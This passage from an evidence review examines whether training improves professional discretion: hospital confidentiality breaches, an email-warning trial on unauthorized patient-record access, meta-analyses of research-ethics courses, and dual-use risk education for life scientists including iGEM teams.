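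The rate of one breach per 62.5 hours includes only breaches that a student happened to notice, and each student saw only a little of what went on. When someone committed the same type of breach several times during a placement, the researchers also appear to have counted it as one repeated breach, and nearly a quarter of the 520 were repeated breaches. Observers find many more when they stand where breaches are likely. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues cite an American study by Ubel and colleagues, who heard comments that breached confidentiality on 14 percent of 259 lift rides, and a study by Mlinek and Pierce, who recorded between three and 24 breaches an hour in the treatment areas of an emergency department. These researchers used different definitions, so their figures do not show that one hospital was more discreet than another.

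Physicians made up 51.4 percent of the 650 people involved in the Spanish breaches. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues suspect a bias, because the students worked mainly under physicians and nobody recorded how long they spent watching each profession. The figure therefore does not show that physicians' years of professional education, which normally covers confidentiality, fail to teach it.

The 51.4 percent figure doesn't show whether physicians are more or less discreet than everyone else in the hospital, because that depends on how much time the students spent observing them. If the students spent 70 percent of their time observing physicians, physicians would have been involved in a breach about once every 69 hours of observation, and everyone else about once every 31. If they spent only 30 percent, the rates would have been about once every 30 hours for physicians and once every 73 for everyone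 else.

Even the right rates would not show whether training works, because physicians know more about patients than orderlies do and have to discuss it more often, including with families in corridors. Premises or organisation accounted for 14.4 percent of physicians' involvement in breaches, compared with 3 percent of nurses'. A fair test would compare similar physicians with and without training, which the Spanish researchers did not do.

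They nevertheless recommend more education because they assume that most breaches come from carelessness and ignorance of the legal and ethical consequences, though they did not measure what anyone knew. They cite a survey by Elger in which many physicians appreciated the importance of confidentiality but did not know how to avoid breaches in daily practice. If that is the problem, practical teaching about where and how to talk might help more than further teaching about why confidentiality matters.

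In some cases an employer could protect patients' privacy by replacing curtains with walls, which help even when a doctor forgets to lower her voice. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues cite two studies of an emergency department by Olsen and co-workers. In the first, 36 percent of patients and relatives overheard conversations. After the department got rid of rooms separated only by curtains, 14 percent of patients overheard staff. The walls may not explain the whole drop, because something else may have changed between the two studies and the first had found no significant difference between curtained and walled rooms.

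The 11 percent of breaches attributed to premises and organisation may understate how much the building matters. The researchers put each breach into a single category from the student's description, and a conversation in a corridor could count either as a disclosure or as the result of having nowhere else to talk. Nearly 38 percent of all breaches took place in corridors, lifts and other public areas.

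### An email after the offence

Hospitals can monitor one kind of indiscretion closely because their computers record who opens each patient's file. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) used such records from a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system detected 444 medical staff opening the files of patients they were not treating and had no permission to look up. On the night they were detected, 219 of them received an email stating that the centre had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

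By the end of July, four of the 219 employees the centre had warned by email (1.8 percent) had repeated the offence, compared with 90 of the 225 it had not warned (40 percent). The warning therefore reduced the risk by 38.2 percentage points (interval roughly 32 to 45), or about 95 percent of the original risk. No phishing course in a large trial has had nearly as large an effect.

It is not entirely clear how the centre chose whom to warn. Jiang and colleagues call their study a nonrandomised trial and followed the reporting guideline for such trials, yet they write that staff were "randomly selected" to receive the email. They do not describe how people were selected or compare the two groups' jobs or experience. Most likely, the centre picked about half of each day's offenders roughly at random, without the documented procedure that a randomised trial requires. The paper also contains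 at least one careless error, since its paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs that has nothing to do with this trial.

Selection is still a poor explanation for so large a difference. If the warned group had contained only half as many people inclined to reoffend as the unwarned group, and the email had done nothing, about 44 warned people would have repeated the offence. Only four did. A bigger worry is that one of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, headed Protenus, which sells hospitals software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in showing that monitoring followed by a warning works. That does not make the result wrong, but an independent team should repeat the trial before hospitals rely on the 95 percent figure.

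### A lesson or a sign of being watched?

The email stated a rule and showed the employee that somebody had noticed the mistake. If staff changed their behaviour because they learned the rule, the trial is good evidence that a short lesson can change conduct when it arrives within hours of a real mistake. The centre forbade staff to open the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation, but people often don't know such rules in detail. Some staff may have thought that they could check on a sick parent, and a personal correction could clear up that misunderstanding for good.

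The pattern of repeat offences fits surveillance at least as well. Of the 326 repeat incidents in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first incident. Repeat offenders were mostly returning to one file, perhaps that of someone they knew, and warned employees stopped when they learned that the centre could see what they were doing. The centre punished nobody during the trial, but staff who received the warning email could reasonably have expected punishment if they carried on.

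The warning's effect also showed no sign of wearing off. All four repeat offences in the warned group came between 20 and 70 days after the first, whereas the unwarned group committed 56 after more than 90 days. In the telephone experiment, by contrast, a leaflet seemed to lose its effect within two weeks. People who know that every lookup leaves a trace have a reason to behave even if they forget the lesson, and opening a file is likely to remind them of the email. But correcting a genuine misunderstanding could also have a lasting effect, so the timing doesn't show whether the warning worked by deterring people or by teaching them.

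Warned staff committed no further offences involving a different patient, while the unwarned group committed 13. This difference would be expected if the warning had taught staff a general rule, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many people were behind the 13 incidents, and a handful of persistent snoopers could account for them all. The researchers also did not check whether warned staff became reluctant to open files they needed for their work.

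A hospital could separate the two explanations by sending some offenders a reminder of the rule that did not mention their own conduct, and telling others only that it logs every access. If the plain reminder worked nearly as well as the original email, the lesson would explain the email's effect. If the reminder did little and the notice about logging worked, the effect would come from deterrence, and might disappear wherever staff believed that nobody was checking. For example, someone afraid to open a neighbour's file might still discuss the neighbour's illness in the lift, where nothing is logged.

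## Whether courses in responsible research improve ethical decisions

The hospital staff who opened patients' files were breaking a rule, so they could be told by email exactly what they had done wrong. Researchers often face decisions that the rules cover vaguely or not at all, and universities try to prepare them with courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR). Studies of these courses provide a large body of evidence on whether teaching improves professional judgement, but nearly all of it comes from written tests.

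### What the courses contain and how researchers test them

American funders have required training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) for more than thirty years. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, requires it at least once in each career stage and at least every four years, according to *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR)*, a page by the course provider CITI Program. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) lists the important topics as research on humans and animals, authorship, intellectual property, mentor-student relations, and data handling. According to *Developing, implementing, and transferring a faculty-led RCR training program* (2025), an account of a programme at Virginia Tech, in-person training has become a box-ticking exercise at many institutions.

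To find out whether a course works, researchers often describe a difficult situation and ask people what they would do. In one test case, a journal editor has sent you a very good manuscript to review, and it contains a new insight that bears on a paper you are writing. You have to choose the most appropriate of four actions. The case partly tests discretion, because reviewers normally receive manuscripts in confidence. You might be tempted to use the insight at once, or you might wait for the paper to come out and cite it, or ask the editor whether you may contact the authors.

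The psychologist Michael Mumford and his colleagues designed a more elaborate test. People read a story set in their own field, in which three or four events occur. For each event, they pick two of 8 to 12 responses, which vary in how ethical they are. Mumford (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, explains that evaluators use such stories partly because real breaches are rare and partly because measuring them raises its own ethical problems.

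Many of the tests are of unknown quality. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles and found that about two thirds used tests that nobody had described as validated. It identified only 15 tests that concerned research practice and had some evidence of reliability or validity. None of the developers of those 15 had reported whether people get a similar score when they retake the test, so a change in someone's score after a course is hard to interpret without a control group.

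### How large the gains are

In 2009, Antes and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 3,041 participants. The average effect was 0.42, which Mumford, one of its co-authors, calls weak but beneficial. The effect was larger, between 0.5 and 0.7, for courses that lasted more than nine hours, used real cases, spread out several kinds of practice, and gave students plenty of contact with the instructor.

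A larger meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies, 106 courses and 10,069 participants. Katsarov and colleagues report its averages as 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. Their own review was narrower. It left out general ethics courses for professions such as nursing, and drew 75 effect sizes from 30 studies of research ethics and integrity:

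| What the test measured | Average effect | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 |
| Judgement | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 |
| Attitude | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 |
| Sensitivity (noticing ethical problems) | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 |

Katsarov and colleagues' figure for behaviour covers planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence in their own abilities. One of the measures was how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. So the figure isn't a measure of conduct, which is what an employer wants to know about. The five effect sizes also come from only 121 people.

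The overall average in this review was 0.52, compared with 0.42 in 2009, but the later reviews report no larger gains in moral judgement than the first. The studies in the 2009 review mostly tested moral judgement, whereas 28 of the 75 later effect sizes come from tests of knowledge, which is easier to teach. The average of the other 47 is about 0.45. For judgement alone it is 0.41, and it falls to 0.33 after a correction for unfavourable studies that seem to be missing from the literature. The figures for reasoning and judgement from Watts and colleagues average about 0.36 when weighted by the number of effect sizes.

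The same mixing of outcomes probably explains an odd result in the 2017 meta-analysis, where courses of under 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61 and those of 16 hours or more only 0.39. Short courses could look better because more of their evaluators tested knowledge. When Katsarov and colleagues analysed knowledge and judgement separately, course length made no significant difference to either.

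Weak study designs may also have inflated some of the gains. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that studies without a control group overestimate effects, especially on knowledge, and that studies with low or undisclosed response rates report larger effects. But in the 2009 data, better-designed studies typically found larger effects, so poor design explains at most part of the gains.

The choice of test seems to matter more. Some evaluators use the Defining Issues Test, which presents general moral dilemmas and gives higher scores to people who put principled reasons ahead of self-interest and convention. No study in the 2022 review found a significant gain on it, even where other outcomes improved a great deal. One team measured judgement with this test and another, but didn't report the Defining Issues Test figures because they weren't significant, so only the more favourable result entered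 the average. Watts and colleagues had also found smaller effects with ready-made tests than with tests designed for the courses.

A defender of the courses could reasonably say that general moral reasoning develops over years, and that a course on research should be tested on research. But the results would look the same if students had learned only to handle cases like those in the course. This matters a great deal for discretion, because trainers often haven't thought of the cases that no rule covers.

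### How sense-making training works

The largest gains in judgement that Mumford describes come from a course he and his colleagues developed at the University of Oklahoma. About 600 students a year take it because they receive a stipend. It teaches sense-making, which means working out what is happening in a situation and how each possible action would affect people. Senior doctoral students teach it face to face over two days, in ten blocks built around cases, role plays and other exercises.

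Suppose the reviewer of the promising manuscript has taken such a course. She first identifies the problem and its causes. She owes the journal confidentiality, but she is competing with the authors. She then examines her own motives and biases, since she may be telling herself that she would have had the idea anyway. Next she forecasts the consequences of each option, including what would happen if the authors recognised their idea in her paper, and considers how the situation looks to them, to the editor and to her own students. She compares it with earlier cases she knows, asking what went wrong in them and whether the same could happen here. Finally, she chooses an option and plans what to do if it turns out badly.

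This procedure is a promising way to teach discretion because none of its steps depends on finding a rule that fits. The ten blocks include research guidelines, but mainly as one of several things to consider.

Scores on Mumford's test rose by between 0.49 and 1.82 across four areas of research practice. The average rise, 0.91, is more than twice the average effect on judgement in the meta-analyses. Students' use of the strategies they had learned also rose, by about 0.7. In separate experiments, researchers prompted people to use particular strategies, for example by getting them to reflect on past experience, and found that applying the strategies well contributed to better decisions.

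Mumford assesses his own course with his own test, though, and the same answers are used to score both ethical decisions and use of the strategies. He measures the gains by comparing students before and after the course, and describes no untrained control group. Students taught to forecast consequences and consider other people will naturally do well on a test that rewards answers that show these habits.

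There is also some evidence that the habits last. Brock and colleagues asked three groups to think aloud while working through four ethical scenarios: doctoral students who had taken the course six months earlier, doctoral students who had not, and academic staff who had not. The trained students paid more attention to other people's perspectives, predicted how a solution would turn out and planned for things going wrong. Both untrained groups relied on experience and personal values. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the groups. They also compared how participants thought, and the trained students' approach may not lead to better decisions.

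Mumford also reports changes at the university. False complaints of misconduct fell, the graduate dean learned of serious incidents sooner, and the people who reported them were doctoral students who had taken the course. This last point is very weak evidence that the course had an effect, because so many doctoral students had taken it that most of those reporting anything would have been among them. He gives no counts for the other changes and no comparison with a university that lacked the course.

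### Practice and discussion

Katsarov and colleagues found that courses using cases improved judgement much more when students dealt with the emotions and pressures involved in real ethical problems, as well as discussing the problems themselves. These courses, which they called practical, improved judgement by 0.63 (interval 0.46 to 0.79). Courses that left out the emotions and pressures, which they called deliberative, improved it by 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30). Teachers don't seem to expect this difference, since half of 99 research-integrity teachers in a European survey thought discussing cases was the best approach.

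The practical courses used methods such as role play, coaching after a personal assessment, and an interactive novel. All of them required students to imagine how they themselves would deal with the problem. Katsarov and colleagues argue that this engages people more than asking what would be right in general, and that it helps to examine the motives and situations that lead people to behave badly.

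The explanation is plausible for discretion. Participants in a seminar can agree that the AI evaluator at dinner should say nothing about her new method. In a role play, she has to word the refusal herself while a colleague plays the disappointed friend, and she may discover that she wants to impress him. She would practise acting under social pressure as well as judging the case.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than its size suggests. There were only 11 effect sizes for judgement from practical courses and 12 from deliberative ones, and nobody had randomly assigned students to one kind or the other. The deliberative courses may also have used general moral tests more often, which would explain some of the gap. Katsarov and colleagues chose their final statistical models after trying hundreds. Their model for judgement accounts for 98 percent of the variation between studies, but with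 only 23 effect sizes, that close a fit is partly a result of trying so many models. Still, they had registered their prediction about practical courses before coding the studies, and the simple averages support it.

Courses in which students applied ethical guidelines did well on knowledge (0.81, compared with 0.43 where the guidelines got only superficial treatment) but, surprisingly, less well on judgement. On judgement they averaged 0.37, while three effect sizes from courses with no guidelines averaged 1.08. Three effect sizes are far too few to support a recommendation to stop teaching rules. But Katsarov and colleagues suggest that rules might hinder judgement because people may resist values they haven't arrived at themselves, and may stop thinking once they've been given the answer. An employer could perhaps avoid both problems by letting trainees work through a case themselves before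 telling them the policy.

### What ordinary courses achieve

Many of the studies in the 2009 meta-analysis evaluated specially funded courses. To study ordinary teaching, Antes, Wang and colleagues contacted more than 200 RCR instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools for *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research* (2010). Forty instructors enrolled their courses, and 173 participants took Mumford's test.

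Participants' decisions did not become more ethical. Mumford reports an average change of −0.08. If scores before and after the course correlated at about 0.5, the 95 percent interval would run from roughly −0.23 to 0.07, which excludes a gain as large as those in the meta-analyses. Decisions on the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, became worse. The instructors had volunteered to have their teaching evaluated, and people who do that are probably better teachers than most.

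Participants became more aware of the situation and of their own motives. But they became less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more inclined to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility. Antes and colleagues suggest that the courses may have led students to put too much weight on avoiding ethical problems, or made them overconfident about handling them.

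Both possibilities are bad for discretion. Someone who has learned mainly to avoid trouble will tend to withhold information that others need. Someone who is overconfident won't ask for advice, although guidance such as the Caldicott Principles recommends asking when a case is unclear. The study had no control group and measured many separate outcomes, so some of these changes could be due to chance or to other events during the term. They are reason for concern but not firm evidence. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* similarly reports that the intervention did not have the hoped-for effect, and that the results leaned towards making people rationalise bad practice.

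The poor result for ordinary courses strengthens the case for sense-making training by making it unlikely that practice at the test accounts for the gain of 0.91. In both evaluations, people took Mumford's test before and after a course. If taking it twice were enough to raise scores, the students on ordinary courses should have improved too. The comparison is imperfect because the students differed and the Oklahoma course was closer to the test.

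### Training, mentoring and admitted misconduct

Written tests don't show whether trained researchers behave any better at work. Anderson and colleagues examined this in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007), using a 2002 survey sent to 4,160 early-career and 3,600 midcareer scientists with NIH funding. The adjusted response rates were 43 percent and 52 percent, respectively. Respondents reported their training, their mentoring and whether they had engaged in eight categories of problematic behaviour.

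Early-career scientists with training in research ethics were more likely than those without it to admit to problems with data. Among midcareer scientists, those whose training combined separate courses with teaching built into other work were less likely to admit to breaking policies, misusing funds or cutting corners.

Ethics training may teach young scientists to recognise lapses in handling data that others would not think to report, so a higher rate of reported lapses does not show that training makes them careless. The result could also be due to chance. If training had no effect and the eight categories were independent, the probability of at least one misleading result at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about a third. The better results for midcareer scientists are also open to doubt, because conscientious people may seek out more training.

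Early-career scientists were less likely to report misbehaving themselves if a mentor had talked to them about ethics or research or had supported them personally, and more likely to if the mentoring had been about finance and professional survival. But mentors were not assigned at random, and an ambitious student may seek out a mentor who talks about survival. If mentoring does have these effects, young scientists are learning what their seniors care about, which would fit the view that discretion depends on workplace norms just as well as the view that it is a skill.

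### Six months after the course

In August 2026, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis published one of the few studies to follow students after an RCR course had ended. The course teaches five strategies much like those of sense-making: seeking help, managing emotions, anticipating consequences, recognising rules and context, and testing assumptions and motives. According to the National Academies, it includes little lecturing and much role play, reflection and work on cases. The Online Ethics Center explains that the team had set out to compare how East Asian and American researchers make decisions, and then revised the course to suit students from different cultures.

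*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) reports on three cohorts of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. The 109 students in the first cohort took the original course, and the 195 in the next two took a revised one. Students on the revised course scored higher on professional decision-making. Since the researchers compared different cohorts, the later students may have scored higher because they were better to begin with or had more experienced teachers.

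The researchers then randomly assigned the 195 students to a control group or to monthly follow-up for five months. The follow-up group described recent professional challenges and what they had done about them, and said how they planned to use the strategies in future. This is a sensible way to encourage transfer, because it makes people regularly connect the course to their own work.

The follow-up reminders did not increase how much participants said they used the strategies. With just under 100 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether the course itself was useful. Of the 11 students interviewed about the follow-up, most thought it had made them more reflective and deliberate. Participants can therefore value an exercise that produces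 no measurable change, which matters for employers who rely on feedback forms.

Students with low scores before the course did show gains that lasted six months. But people with unusually low scores tend to do better next time even if they learn nothing, because some of them were having a bad day. A comparable test, the Professional Decision-Making in Research measure, has two versions whose scores correlate at 0.70, according to van Loon and colleagues. With that correlation, people who scored ten points below average on one version would score about seven below on the other, on average, a gain of three points without any teaching. Only a comparison with untrained students who scored equally low could show how much of the lasting improvement came from the course.

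Another recent evaluation measured only confidence. *Building capacity in translational research ethics among early-stage investigators* describes a pilot course for clinicians who also do research. Afterwards, participants felt better able to notice ethical problems, reason about them and act. Confidence may help someone refuse an awkward request. But if the concern about ordinary courses is right, greater confidence without greater skill is harmful, and the pilot's ratings don't show whether participants' skill improved.

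### Confidences and real conduct

The better courses probably help people choose well in written cases where the right answer takes some thought. The average gain in judgement, about 0.4, is worth having, and practice that involves people personally seems to produce larger gains. This counts against a strong version of the view that character fixes judgement.

A gain of this size could easily have no detectable effect on conduct. With a correlation of about 0.35 between judgement and conduct, it would improve conduct by at most about 0.14. A trial would need around 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, but the studies that Katsarov and colleagues combined had an average sample of about 48. Only two of the 15 tests that van Loon and colleagues examined covered behaviour, and in one of those, people rated the behaviour of the head of their laboratory.

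Confidentiality appears in six of the 15 tests. These test whether people know the correct procedure, know what counts as a breach and how to respond to one, or can spot a threat to anonymity in a story. None covers when breaking a confidence might be justified. One test includes a case in which a scientist discovers that her findings could have seriously harmful consequences, a subject that courses on the misuse of biology cover more directly. So even the strongest evidence that RCR courses improve judgement comes mostly from decisions about matters such as authorship, data and consent.

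Researchers could fill this gap with the existing kind of test by writing cases in pairs. In one version of the manuscript case, the reviewer finds an insight that would help her own paper. In the other, she finds an error suggesting that patients in an ongoing trial are receiving a dangerous dose. Someone who has learned only that manuscripts are secret would handle the first case well but fail to report the danger in the second.

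## Whether life scientists can be taught to recognise dual-use risks

Dual-use education is about how other people might misuse research, whereas courses in responsible research mostly teach scientists their duties to colleagues, journals and the subjects of their experiments. Scientists must learn to recognise that someone could misuse their work and to estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do. They then have to decide whether to change the project, report the problem, withhold some of the details or publish as planned.

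The need to recognise dual-use risks can arise in unlikely places. In 2018 two students entered the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), a yearly synthetic biology contest for student teams. Their team wanted to break down electronic waste, but the two students realised that someone might use the same method to damage working electronics, such as a car's navigation system. According to iGEM's *Dual-Use Research Workshops* (2021), they had never heard the term "dual-use" until they started worrying about this misuse.

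### Recognising one's own work

In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 life scientists. Only 1,570 completed it, about 16 percent, and another 384 answered part of it. The council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) warns against generalising the results to all American life scientists, partly because people who work with dangerous organisms may have been more likely to reply.

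The questionnaire defined dual-use research as work that others could misapply for bioterrorism. Of the 1,376 active researchers who answered, 215 (16 percent) thought their own work had this potential. Respondents also saw a list of seven categories of experiment that a government advisory board had identified for possible special review, such as making a vaccine less effective or a pathogen easier to spread. Only 82 said their work fell into any of them.

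In *Results of the Survey*, the main chapter of the National Academies' report, only about 27 percent of respondents who said they did dual-use research thought it belonged in one of the seven categories. Of the 82 who did place their work in one of those categories, 30 percent did not consider it dual-use.

Respondents had just read both the definition and the list, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the disagreement. To answer, they had to compare a general description with the details of their own experiments, and "could be misapplied" can be interpreted in many ways. A course could teach the definition and the seven categories in an hour and greatly improve quiz scores, but its graduates might still be unsure whether either applied to their current work.

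The respondents may still have been right. The seven categories cover only microbes and toxins, and the National Academies point out that this leaves out other work with obvious potential for misuse, such as a published analysis of a possible attack on the American milk supply. The advisory board also didn't assume that every experiment on its list would be dual-use. No expert examined the respondents' projects, so the survey can't distinguish scientists who misjudged their work from those who saw a danger not on the list.

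Answers to another question suggest that some respondents did misclassify their work. A quarter said they had worked at some point with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the American government regulates most strictly. The National Academies estimate that fewer than 10 percent of the country's life scientists could legally have been working with them at the time. Part of the gap is probably real, because the question covered whole careers and the rules exempt small quantities of some toxins. But the questionnaire did not include the list of agents, and some respondents may not have known what was on it.

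### How scientists are taught

Universities have offered little teaching on dual-use risks. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) describes a survey of 142 life-science degree courses in 29 European countries. Three had an optional module on biosecurity (protecting biology from deliberate misuse), and another 36 at least mentioned it. In the United States, researchers found relevant programmes at 14 universities, which used lectures, case studies, simulations and modules within courses on responsible research. Neither survey tested what students learned.

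*Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024) describes many other efforts. Two British academics began a series of 90 seminars in 13 countries in 2005, and reported that scientists knew little about dual-use research. That finding reflects what people knew beforehand more than what the seminars taught them. Over 6,000 people had taken a free online course by early 2024, which shows demand for it. Other educators have tried graphic novels and paper escape games. Millett and colleagues concede that the effects of the many small, short projects are hard to assess.

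Some programmes combine several methods. *The GIBACHT fellowship* describes training for people with experience in public health or medicine, who work through 20 online modules with quizzes and then meet for a five-day workshop.

Simulations look more promising, because courses in responsible research improved judgement more when students had to imagine handling a problem themselves. In a role play, a student might have to tell an ambitious supervisor that their best result should not appear in full. But the National Research Council says only that programmes offered simulations, and gives no results for them.

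Mancini (2016), in *Education and Security*, a doctoral thesis on teaching scientists about deliberately caused disease, sets out four levels at which to evaluate such courses:

- reaction: whether participants found the course worthwhile
- learning: whether they know more or can do more afterwards
- behaviour: whether they act differently at work
- result: whether the risk of deliberate disease has fallen

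A feedback form would measure the reaction of the students with the electronic waste project. An evaluator could measure their learning by asking them to find the danger in an unfamiliar project before and after a workshop, and their behaviour by checking months later whether they had raised concerns about their own projects. The result would be hardest to measure, because biological attacks are so rare that even a course that halved the risk would have no visible effect for many years.

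Mancini gives several examples of courses that met their learning objectives. He also presents tools for evaluating behaviour and risk, but writes that results at those two levels are "still scarce". He had worked on such programmes himself and would have had good reason to report these results if he had them.

### The iGEM studies

iGEM is a good place to test dual-use education because its students have real projects to which they can apply what they learn. Vinke and colleagues, in *The Dual-Use Education Gap* (2022), first surveyed life-science students between July and September 2018. They received 192 responses from 74 universities in 29 countries. Only 41 percent understood the term "dual-use", according to Millett and colleagues, and over half said that their university did not teach the subject. Over half were also concerned about the misuse of biology and keen to learn more.

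Vinke and colleagues then used the answers to design a workshop, which they tested within the iGEM community. iGEM describes what appears to be an improved version from 2021. Former competitors and members of iGEM's safety committee led a two-hour session in which students worked together to find the risks in two real cases and learned ways of thinking about dual-use problems in their own projects.

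The study's abstract mentions no comparison group and gives no figure for what participants gained. It concludes that education has so far failed to include dual-use issues, which suggests a need for workshops but doesn't show whether this one worked. Understanding the term "dual-use" is also a poor measure of recognising the risk, since the students with the electronic waste project spotted the danger before they knew what to call it.

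*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* provides a little evidence about what teams did after workshops. It reports that 15 iGEM teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects in 2021. One did so after attending an iGEM workshop, and three others had been to similar workshops run by local associations.

This is the right kind of outcome to count, because the teams were judging their own work. But 11 of the 15 teams that recognised a risk had not attended such a workshop. The four that had make up 27 percent, which would be impressive if only 5 percent of all teams had attended, but not if half had. Keen teams may also be more likely both to attend and to look for risks. iGEM could find out whether the workshops help by inviting a random half of its teams. Reviewers who did not know which teams had attended could then check both the risks that teams reported and the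 projects in which they reported none.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) tested a simpler exercise than a workshop. In 2021, 49 recent iGEM participants and 18 experienced reviewers each assessed up to four real projects. The students rated each project's risk from 1 to 5 right after reading about it. They then answered a series of questions, adapted from American government guidance, about what harm the project could do and how likely that was, and rated the risk again.

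The researchers expected that working through the questions might change the students' minds, but the average ratings afterwards did not differ significantly from the first ones, either overall or for any single project. The questions may still have had effects that this comparison missed, because the average could have stayed the same if some students raised their ratings and others lowered them. The students also had no teacher and received no feedback. The study is therefore evidence against relying on a checklist alone, but it provides little evidence about whether a good course would work.

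It would also have been hard to mark the students' answers, because the experienced reviewers disagreed widely among themselves.

### What researchers are now required to learn

A US policy issued in 2024 required institutions with federal funding for life-science research to train everyone working with the biological agents it covered, as UCLA explains in its guidance to researchers. On 20 July 2026 the government replaced that policy with a stricter one, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies.

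The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work on a biological agent that could produce certain listed outcomes and seriously harm society. It also bans funding for some research abroad. Before funding or work can go ahead, each party involved must review the research and attest that it does not fall into a prohibited category.

Neither ASPR's summary nor *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), mentions a duty to train anyone. But NIH says that agencies have 120 days to publish guidance on carrying out the policy, which gives them until about 17 November 2026, and the guidance could include training.

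The duty to attest makes recognising risks more important, whatever happens to the training. Before signing, a researcher has to decide whether her experiment could produce one of the listed outcomes, and the respondents in 2007 found a similar comparison difficult. Her signature shows that she has decided, but she may have had no practice with similar cases.

Other training requirements touch on the subject only indirectly. In 2009 NIH included the social effects of research among the topics it suggested for its compulsory courses in responsible conduct, and instructors can choose whether to discuss dual-use research under that heading. NIH's *Request for Comment* on a draft biosafety policy notes that existing NIH guidelines also require training for research with some dangerous influenza viruses. The guidelines mention that training alongside containment and occupational health, however,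 and preventing laboratory accidents takes different skills from deciding what to publish.

International rules are looser still. The treaty banning biological weapons obliges governments to take any measures necessary to prevent their development, and the World Health Organization recommends education as one way of managing biological risks, but neither requires universities to teach about those risks.

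### Too little teaching, or the wrong remedy?

Advocates of dual-use education say that awareness is low because hardly anyone teaches the subject. Low awareness is well documented, and *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research from eight countries, including Kenya, Ukraine and the United States. The shortage of teaching seems to have persisted. Between 2017 and 2022, an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction spent over $1.6 billion on biological security. Millett and colleagues found that only seven of its 311 projects focused mainly on teaching students or young professionals about dual-use issues and responsible science. Those seven cost less than $4 million, about 0.25% of the total.

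Millett and colleagues themselves quote a review of education projects that found no significant improvement in what life scientists knew about dual-use problems. This doesn't count heavily against two decades of courses, because they reached too few people. The United States alone employed about 146,000 life scientists with doctorates in 2003. Even if all 6,000 people who took the free online course had been among them, it would have reached only about 4 percent.

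It is harder to show that teaching is the main source of awareness. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions in Switzerland in which scientists who worked with pathogens were among the most aware of misuse, and described it as a regular topic in their laboratories. Graduate students said their courses had left misuse out, even when they covered scientific integrity and biosafety. The students' experience supports the case for teaching, but the scientists seem to have learned from their work and colleagues. A lecture might not have the same effect on someone whose laboratory never discusses the subject.

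The more serious objection is that awareness might not change what scientists do. Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed researchers at a leading American university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses (*Unmet Expectations*, 2025). Different groups answered questions about laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, and the release of information that others could use to cause harm. Among those asked about releasing information, 93 percent agreed at least slightly that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility, but only 7 percent had received training on it.

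Greene and colleagues also asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider each risk, and how often the respondents did so themselves. Only four of 22 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff considered the risk of releasing information at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should, compared with four of six faculty members. The most common answer among non-faculty was that they had never considered it. Most respondents thought that career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering the risks of their work or made no difference.

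These people said they cared when asked, but they didn't act accordingly. A course that only persuaded them that misuse was their responsibility would tell them what they already believed.

Respondents' answers about accidents offer even less support for training. About 70 percent had received training on accidents, ten times the share for information release. Greene and colleagues write that respondents met their own expectations more often for accidents, but their counts show nearly the same proportion, with seven of 25 for accidents and eight of 28 for information release. Training may still have helped, since respondents thought about accidents more often than about the other risks and may have fallen short only because they also held themselves to a higher standard. The groups were also very small.

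The 2007 survey offers some support for the opposite view, that recognition does affect conduct. Among respondents who considered their work dual-use, 38 percent had changed how they did or discussed their research because of concerns about misuse, compared with 11 percent of the others. Scientists with more dangerous projects have more reason to change them, which could explain the gap. But the gap was smaller between respondents whose work fell into one of the seven official categories and those whose work did not (34 percent compared with 14), so scientists' own views of their work predicted their behaviour somewhat better than the official categories did. Some may have called their work dual-use because they had already taken precautions with it.

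The advocates are probably right that many scientists fail to recognise dual-use risks partly because nobody has taught them to look. But teaching alone, as the sceptics argue, probably won't make them look regularly in a laboratory where the subject never comes up and everybody is hurrying to publish.

### Disclosure and excessive caution

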